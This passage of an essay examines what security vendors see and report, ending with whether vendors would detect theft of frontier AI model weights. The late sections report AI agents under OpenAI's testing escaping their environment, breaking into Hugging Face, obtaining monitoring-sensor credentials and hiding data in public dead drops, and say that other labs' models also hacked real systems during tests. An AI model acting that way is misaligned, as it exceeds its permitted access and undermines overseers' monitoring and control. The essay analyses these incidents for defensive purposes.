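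Reports that do get written may be vague. One investigator recalled a long argument with a lawyer over whether a report could say that "the server was vulnerable". A few lawyers worried that a court might demand the Slack messages investigators sent each other.

Such advice could weaken detection across customers, although the researchers did not measure this. An analyst can add a hash to the vendor's database without writing a report. But she will find it harder to recognise how a group moves through a network if her colleagues avoided recording that in earlier cases.

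Lawyers may also separate an investigation from the vendor's existing telemetry. If a vendor was already monitoring the victim, most lawyers end that contract and write a new one for the investigation. A minority prefer to hire a different company, because a court is then more likely to accept that the company was hired for legal reasons. The new investigators then have to learn a network that the old vendor may have been recording for years.

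Lawyers defended these practices. Most thought victims were just as likely to follow spoken advice, and some said that working repeatedly with the same investigators made up for any delay. Lawyers also have a duty to protect their clients, who gain little from a frank report that helps someone sue them. But Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, note that lawyers owe their dominant role partly to their "purported capacity" to keep findings confidential. A client may give up a useful report to get that confidentiality, and a court may later refuse to protect it.

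Woods and colleagues discuss a special legal protection for breach investigations, combined with a duty to record and share certain evidence. Without that duty, the protection would mainly make it harder for customers and shareholders to prove that a company had been careless. The problem may be smaller outside the United States, where the researchers heard that lawyers are less central.

### Waiting on purpose

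A vendor may also delay a warning to avoid helping the hackers, as Google does by sending its warnings in batches. Investigators have a similar reason to wait before removing an intruder. In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to choose between shutting down the hacked systems and leaving them running. Leaving them on let it study the intrusion and check for overlooked weaknesses that would let the hackers return.

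The police may also want the vendor to delay its warning. Suppose officers are secretly watching a server that controls backdoors in 40 organisations. If the vendor warns all 40, some will disconnect their machines, and the hackers will notice and abandon the server. If it waits two weeks, the hackers get 14 more days of access to each organisation, or 560 days in total. In that time, the police might find another ten victims who would otherwise have stayed infected for 100 more days each, or 1,000 days in total. By this crude measure, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of finding them is above 56%.

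Victims have no say in whether a vendor delays its warning, and a delay harms some more than others. Two more weeks may matter little to a company whose designs the hackers copied last year, but they could be disastrous for a journalist whose messages identify a source. The vendor could warn the journalist separately by telephone, though each person it tells makes a leak more likely.

Knake thinks companies overstate the harm from detailed warnings. He bases this on the US government's experience but gives no examples. His argument is about how much detail to include in a warning, so it doesn't settle when to send one. He also cites the US Attorney General's guidelines on helping victims, under which officials should carefully choose what to tell victims and how to contact them, to avoid compromising an investigation.

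### Fear of retaliation

Microsoft executives reportedly worried about angering China when they decided what to tell the Hotmail victims of 2011. A similar accusation came up in February 2026 about a published report.

Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, described a group it called TGR-STA-1030, which it had first detected in early 2025. The group had broken into government bodies and critical infrastructure in 37 countries and scouted targets in nearly every country. Unit 42, the company's research team, wrote only that the hackers were "state-aligned" and operated out of Asia.

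Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft had linked the group to Beijing and that the researchers were confident of the link. The sources said Palo Alto executives had the draft changed for fear that China would retaliate against the company's staff there or its clients elsewhere (Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, 2026). Palo Alto lists five offices in China, and more than 70 people there name it as their employer on LinkedIn.

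The company first told Reuters, "Attribution is irrelevant." A spokeswoman then said the wording had nothing to do with Chinese "procurement regulations" and called any suggestion otherwise "speculative and false". She said the company had chosen the wording to best inform and protect governments. In the statements Reuters quoted, the company disputed the motive but did not deny that a draft had named China. The sources did not say which executives were involved or give the draft's exact words.

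Attentive readers could still infer a good deal. According to the published report, the hackers' activity fitted a time zone that includes China, and they turned to Czech government systems after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the competitor SentinelOne, openly linked the activity to China.

The company's first answer is more or less right for a security team that only wants to block the hackers' servers. A foreign ministry has more use for the name of the country responsible. If it knows that China was reading its mail, it can consider which negotiations the hackers wanted to follow and what their government now knows. The vendor could tell the ministry privately, but the Reuters report does not show whether Palo Alto did.

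#### China's ban on foreign security software

The sources connected the change to a January order in which Chinese authorities told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto, Fortinet and Check Point. Fox Business' *China bans dozen US and Israeli cybersecurity firms over national security concerns* also listed CrowdStrike. Bloomberg saw a directive that gave companies until mid-2026 to switch to Chinese products, according to The Edge Singapore.

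Aaj TV's *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026), another version of Reuters' reporting, says nobody had established how many companies received the order. The order may not have been a punishment for accusing China. The Times of Israel's *Beijing tells local firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* reports that Beijing wanted to replace Western technology with Chinese products anyway.

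The authorities' stated concern was that the software could collect confidential data and send it abroad. Endpoint agents do send records to their vendors, who need them to compare customers. A government that distrusts the vendor's home country therefore has some reason to object, whatever its other motives. But if Chinese companies remove the software, the vendors can no longer see who is attacking those companies.

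Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studies the history of attribution, told Reuters that publicly naming those responsible had always been risky and that a company with local staff must also consider their safety. Vendors without staff or customers in China have less to lose, so they may publicly link a group to China even when a competitor won't.

Microsoft typically contacts the Chinese government at a high level after incidents like the 2023 email hack, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. That year it first did so on 17 August, weeks after it had locked the hackers out and published its findings. The Board was pleased that Microsoft had waited. If Microsoft had made contact earlier, it could have revealed what it knew to the hackers' government while the hackers were still reading the email.

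### Vendors and their own governments

An American vendor that discovers an American intelligence operation has strong reasons to keep quiet. It may sell to the Pentagon, and many of its customers would object if it exposed their government's spies.

Such silence is difficult to prove, because nobody can count the reports that vendors decided not to write. The best indirect evidence comes from Maschmeyer and colleagues, who recorded the governments that public reports blamed for digital attacks on civil society (activists, journalists, charities and similar targets). They compared vendors' reports with those from independent research centres such as Citizen Lab, a university group that investigates such attacks.

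| Government blamed | Vendors | Independent centres |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia or Iran | 35 | 6 |
| Any other | 5 | 11 |

The vendors' other five attributions were to Vietnam, North Korea and Lebanon. The independent centres also blamed Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait and Mexico, which all have close ties with the United States. The vendors blamed none of these governments.

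Political loyalty is only one possible reason these vendors report less on American spies. Most of the vendors are based in North America, and their customers worry most about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so reports on those countries sell best. The vendors' sensors are also in their customers' networks, which American spies may have less reason to enter.

Vendors have sometimes investigated operations linked to their own governments. The American company Symantec was among the vendors that analyzed Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Explaining how a program works is much less risky for a vendor than saying who ordered it, and customers need the explanation more.

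### Whose cases get published

The comparison of governments was part of a larger study of what vendors leave out of their public reports. Maschmeyer and colleagues collected 700 such reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 by vendors and 71 by independent centres. Of the vendors' reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. Eight vendor reports tracked the use of commercial spyware, and two of those mentioned civil society.

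"A Tale of Two Cybers" argues that vendors choose to report publicly on cases with an unusual method, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker. Vendors have less reason to report an attack on a charity, because a charity is rarely a promising customer and hackers can often get into its mailboxes with an ordinary phishing email.

The totals cannot prove a bias, because nobody knows what share of all state hacking targets civil society. Independent centres can't supply that figure either, since they look specifically for attacks on civil society. Deibert, one of the researchers, also founded Citizen Lab, so he was comparing vendors partly with his own organisation.

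The case of the Russian group APT28 gives stronger evidence. Of the vendors' 57 reports on the group, only 15 mentioned civil society, and two made it a priority. Yet when the security company SecureWorks counted the targets of one APT28 phishing campaign in 2016, it found that 36% belonged to civil society. Citizen Lab found 21% for another campaign. Someone who read only the vendors' reports would think APT28 had little interest in activists and journalists.

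Lenny Zeltser, who works in the industry, defended companies that concentrate on what they know best. He told Cybersecurity Dive that if society finds their coverage insufficient, it should ask government organisations to fill the gap with taxpayers' money. Government help could work for a charity attacked by a foreign power, but it would be of little use to a dissident whose own government is reading her mail.

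The shortage of public reports about attacks on civil society does not show that vendors are unaware of them or fail to warn the victims, because a vendor may warn people it never writes about. In October 2021, Google warned roughly 14,000 Gmail users about phishing by APT28, regardless of whether buyers of threat reports would have been interested in those users. Civil society was also a common subject in the paid reports that Bouwman and colleagues studied.

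The risk that a target gets no warning probably depends on the kind of vendor. Google can see attacks on free mailboxes as well as paid ones. A company that sells endpoint agents gets no telemetry from a human rights group that cannot afford them, so it may not know of any attack to warn the group about.

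## Whether a frontier AI developer's vendors would see its model weights being stolen

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Unlike a small human rights group, it can afford almost any security product. A foreign government could badly want its model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A thief needs to succeed only once, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has the original.

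### Who watches the developers

A developer has good reason not to reveal which security products it uses, because hackers could test their malware against the same ones. But some developers publish lists of the outside companies that handle their customers' data, including cloud hosts. According to the list that OpenAI (2026) updated on 9 July, its business customers' data may pass through machines run by Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's list from June, lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft as hosts for all Anthropic's products. A copy that ConductAtlas stored in September has the same three hosts, and Anthropic confirms that it uses several cloud providers.

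These lists are limited evidence of which vendors would see a theft. Both include companies that manage logins, such as Okta and WorkOS, but in the listed roles those companies handle customers' logins. A hacker with an employee's password might never touch their systems. The lists also don't show where the developers keep unreleased models or which endpoint agent runs on their staff's laptops.

CrowdStrike has given the most hints about endpoint protection. AllMind's *Q1 2027 CrowdStrike Holdings Inc Earnings Call* quotes its chief executive, George Kurtz, telling investors in June 2026 of "even the frontier AI labs relying on Falcon". On another call in August, according to Stock Alarm's transcript, he announced a deal worth at least $10 million a year that extended CrowdStrike's cloud security across an unnamed frontier lab's growing data centres. He also claimed to protect the "AI cloud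 and labs" of an unnamed technology conglomerate. So CrowdStrike probably has sensors in the data centres of at least one frontier developer. But Kurtz was trying to impress investors, and he did not say what he meant by a frontier lab.

The public links between CrowdStrike and particular developers are weaker evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. OpenAI (2026) named CrowdStrike as an adviser in the response. OpenAI's head of security has endorsed Project QuiltWorks, in which CrowdStrike and its partners look for weaknesses in clients' systems. When CrowdStrike (2026) added an Anthropic model to its products, an executive said that "the frontier labs choose CrowdStrike", but he was talking about AI products for CrowdStrike's customers. OpenAI and Anthropic could work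 with CrowdStrike in all these ways and still have another company's security agent on their laptops.

OpenAI has a security monitoring tool with sensors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's escaped agents found the sensors' credentials among 956 stored secrets, but did not name the tool's maker.

Google trains frontier models at Google DeepMind and rents computers to two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its threat researchers could use what they learn from attacks on Google to protect these rivals. But the rivals may not want to send Google detailed records of how they train and store their models, and withholding those records would limit what Google can notice.

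Google, Microsoft and Amazon can also compare an attack on a developer with attacks on many other kinds of customer. CoreWeave, which mainly rents out computers for AI, has machines close to the weights but a narrower range of customers. It doesn't run mailboxes for foreign ministries, for example, so it wouldn't learn about a hacker's server from an attack on a diplomat. A specialist host can buy this kind of information from a security vendor. CrowdStrike announced a collaboration with Cerebras in 2026, but the announcement alone doesn't show that the machines running OpenAI's models have a CrowdStrike sensor.

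Meta and xAI have built their own large data centres. Because the developer is also the host there, no outside cloud company keeps a second record of what the administrators do.

### Five stages of a theft

Suppose hackers working for a government want the weights of a new model. They approach an engineer at the developer, log in with her account, move through the network, get access to the storage that holds the weights, and copy them out.

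| Stage | Vendors likely to have a sensor | Would it look odd to an outsider? | Would other customers' data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching staff | Mail provider, endpoint vendor | Often | A lot, if the hackers reuse a server, file or trick |
| Logging in | Login provider | Sometimes | Somewhat |
| Moving through the network | Endpoint vendor, cloud host | Sometimes | Somewhat |
| Getting access to the weights | Cloud host | Rarely | Little |
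| Copying them out | Cloud host | Rarely | Very little, unless another victim's data went to the same place |

The engineer might get an email with an attachment from a supposed recruiter, and the mail provider may have seen similar emails go to chip makers and universities. If the hackers send the file through a private messaging app instead, the endpoint agent may still record what the file does once she opens it on her work laptop.

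When the hackers log in, the login provider records the device, the internet address and the time. A login from a new computer in another country would look suspicious. But COLD RELIC avoided this by connecting through a home internet line near its victim, and hackers who have infected the account holder's laptop could log in from that. The provider might still recognise the home line's address if the hackers had used it against another customer.

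Once the hackers are inside, a vendor has to tell them apart from AI researchers, whose normal work can look suspicious. If an accountant starts 500 machines at midnight and copies a terabyte of data, her account has probably been compromised, but a researcher who does the same may be running an experiment. Developers also test how well their models can hack, so their telemetry may contain real but authorized attacks. A vendor that mostly protects banks and hospitals could easily raise too many alarms, or switch off the rules that cause them.

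Elastic, which sells an endpoint agent, matched each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules in its products. Some of these rules detect actions that most intruders need to take, such as accessing stored credentials, so they don't depend on knowing the attacker. But Elastic made the comparison when it already knew what had happened, and it had an interest in finding matches. A better test would also count the false alarms the rules raise on a normal day at an AI developer.

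An endpoint agent would see even less of hackers who stayed on firewalls and hypervisors, as the BRICKSTORM hackers did.

At the fourth stage, the cloud host's control plane log may show that the engineer's account opened the storage that holds the weights, but the host cannot tell whether she needed to. Experience from other customers hardly helps, since the hackers are using the developer's own accounts and tools. The developer can make the intrusion easier to recognise by adding a decoy, such as a file that looks like weights but no legitimate program reads. If someone opens it, even an outsider can tell that something is probably wrong.

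The copying may be the hardest part for an outsider to judge, because only the developer knows which transfers it has approved. The developer has to copy the weights to every data centre that runs the model for customers. OpenAI's list gives five countries for CoreWeave and six for Google. Those hosts probably run its models, and if so, large legitimate transfers between companies and countries must be routine. A host might see two terabytes leaving for another cloud company, but not whose account receives them. If the developer moved 500 terabytes in a day, a two-terabyte theft would add only 0.4% to its traffic.

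### Hackers who reuse nothing, and insiders

A government that wants frontier weights has only a few possible targets, so it can prepare a separate server and backdoor for each. Vendors may then have little to compare across customers, even from the first stage of the attack.

A vendor is also less likely to notice a campaign that has only a few victims. If hackers broke into five developers, and a vendor had sensors at all five but noticed only 2% of intrusions, its chance of discovering the campaign would be about 10% at best, and lower if the hackers used the same method everywhere.

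The hackers could instead go through a supplier, for example by hiding malicious code in software that a developer's engineers use. If thousands of other companies use the software too, any of them might raise the alarm, as happened with SolarWinds. A state that wants to stay hidden therefore has some reason to avoid widely used software, even if it is the easiest way in.

An employee who steals the weights uses her own account and laptop, so she doesn't need a phishing email or a stolen password. She also leaves no trace in other customers' records. An endpoint agent can record that she uploaded a large file or connected an external disk, but the developer has to decide in advance which of these actions should raise an alarm.

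North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities are a partial exception. One person may apply to many companies with the same documents or work for several from the same equipment, so a vendor that catches the person at one company can warn the others. A long-serving engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or threatened would not leave such evidence at other companies.

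### What the guidance recommends

The best-known guidance on this problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It describes 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights and defines five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

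The main recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and running a programme against insider threats. A developer can do all of this without knowing anything about attacks on other companies. This supports the view that vendors' wider knowledge matters less in the last stages of a theft, when the developer must rely mainly on its own controls.

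The first recommendation is hard to follow while selling a popular AI service. A developer that spreads its models over six hosts has more computers to serve customers, but also more places where someone could steal the weights. It can be stricter with an unreleased model, which needs to be in far fewer places.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced controls that included requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are large, the second measure would slow their theft. Anthropic aimed these protections mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, so the announcement is not evidence that the protections would stop a foreign intelligence service.

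A rough calculation shows what such a limit can do. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, for a total of two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy them is

*size in bits ÷ bits per second.*

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days |
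| 1.5 megabits per second | 123 days |

Without a strict limit on how fast data can leave the network, the hackers could finish copying the weights before anyone had read the first alert. A limit of 10 megabits per second would give the developer almost three weeks to notice. But Mandiant's median time to discover espionage is 122 days, so the hackers could still finish before being discovered unless somebody was also watching for slow copying.

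The developer may have to set the limit high enough for the same systems to send answers to customers. If 10,000 customers each received 50 words per second at six bytes a word, the text alone would need 24 megabits per second. A system that only stores an unreleased model doesn't serve customers, so its limit can be much lower.

Limits on outbound data also make it easier for an outside vendor to help. If the developer tells its cloud host how much data should leave a system at most, the host can raise an alarm as soon as the total exceeds that limit. The developer still has to allow exceptions for its own transfers, and would need to guard the power to approve them as carefully as it guards the weights.

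### How recent incidents came to light

The following incidents at AI developers give some idea of who tends to notice first, although none was a theft of frontier weights by a state.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best documented case. An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board about a month before OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call traced the suspicious activity to agents that were using the board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

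Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on 16 July. The company had discovered the intrusion with its own detection system, which uses AI to pick out the important alerts. It did not yet know whose agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day, still unaware that the agents were its own. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on Artifactory, the software through which its test machines downloaded packages. The next day it asked Hugging Face for help cancelling some credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI only then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

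OpenAI also wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. That is consistent with the timeline, since each company found the part of the intrusion on its own network and neither could see all of it until they talked to each other.

An outside company also had evidence. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* presents material from a threat intelligence platform that automatically catalogued 544 objects the agents had stored in two public Hugging Face repositories. The platform recorded the uploads on 11 and 12 July, several days before Hugging Face's disclosure. But a system can collect files without anyone understanding them, and it was Hugging Face's own detection that exposed the intrusion.

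OpenAI's sensor raised an alert nearly three weeks before the disclosure, but the people who read it misjudged it. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also describes warning signs that OpenAI missed despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. An outside vendor might not have done better. The agents were taking a hacking test, so an analyst who didn't know its rules could reasonably have assumed that attacks on the network were part of it.

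In the following weeks, Axios reports, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

Outside attackers have reached OpenAI through software that many other companies also use. On 31 March 2026, hackers believed to have links to North Korea tampered with a widely used programming library called Axios. An automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious version. Claims Journal's *OpenAI IDs Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool* (2026) reports that this process had access to the certificate that proves OpenAI's Mac apps are genuine. OpenAI made Mac users update their apps as a precaution and said nobody had accessed user data.

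A similar attack through TanStack, another source of programming tools, reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI hired an outside incident responder, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*.

Retrospective searches suit attacks like these, because the same malicious file arrives at a great many companies.

### What a developer can ask its vendors for

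Some of Microsoft's customers missed a warning in 2024. To avoid this, a developer can give each vendor and cloud host the names and phone numbers of several people, at least one of whom is always on duty. It can also agree on a way for those people to check that a caller is genuine. Company email is a poor choice for this check because the hackers may be reading it.

The developer and its vendors should also agree on what happens after an alarm, as OpenAI's decision of 27 June shows. The contract could specify who may stop a test or a transfer, and how long the vendor should wait before calling someone more senior. Intruders spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend, and the company says it has since improved its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

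Some alarms could stop a transfer automatically. Frequent stops would waste computing time by interrupting training runs, but stopping automatically seems reasonable for a few events that should never happen, such as a program reading a decoy or more data leaving a storage system than the limit allows.

A developer could ask its cloud hosts to keep control plane and storage logs for two years, and it could keep its own network device logs for as long. Two years would have covered the nearly 17-month BRICKSTORM intrusion that CISA investigated. The developer should store a copy of the logs where its ordinary administrators cannot change it. OpenAI's agents got hold of credentials for its monitoring sensors, so an intruder might be able to interfere with the monitoring system too.

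The vendor's analysts know how hackers behave, and the developer's engineers know what their own network normally does, so it makes sense for them to search the telemetry together. Suppose a developer makes 400 large transfers a day and the vendor's software flags 1% of them, so the vendor would have to examine 1,460 alarms a year. If the developer can show that 99% of the flagged transfers were on its list of approved jobs, only about 15 remain, which an analyst could investigate properly.

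At least part of the technology for such a search already exists. CrowdStrike offers a service in which its analysts look for intruders in data from other companies' products as well as its own. The developer would have to trust the analysts with sensitive details of its operations. It should also limit what they keep, because state hackers break into security vendors too, as Midnight Blizzard did at Microsoft.

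The contract should say what the vendor may tell other developers. Removing the victim's name from a warning protects a law firm fairly well, because there are thousands of law firms. It would protect a frontier developer much less, because the recipients could probably guess which of a handful of rivals was the victim. But a developer that refuses to share anything for this reason makes it harder for the vendor to warn the next target. The contract could let the vendor share certain traces immediately, such as a server address, and require it to ask permission for everything else. Developers could also tell each other when they see hackers use their models to plan an attack on a rival, which Anthropic was in a position to notice with GTG-1002.

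A developer with one company's endpoint agents might choose another company to monitor its network traffic, so that the second may still detect hackers who avoid the first. A merger can end this independence. *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy Zscaler, whose services check and filter companies' internet traffic, for about $43.9 billion in shares. The deal still has to pass regulatory review. If it goes through, a developer that uses both will have one vendor instead of two. It would be sensible for a developer to reserve the right to leave after a takeover and take its stored records with it.

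Adding a vendor can also give attackers another way in. Security products often have extensive access to the machines they protect, and the SolarWinds hackers reached their victims through trusted monitoring software. The developer has to consider this risk most carefully for the systems that hold the weights. A sensor there could record the most important part of a theft, but anyone who took control of it might also get close to the weights.
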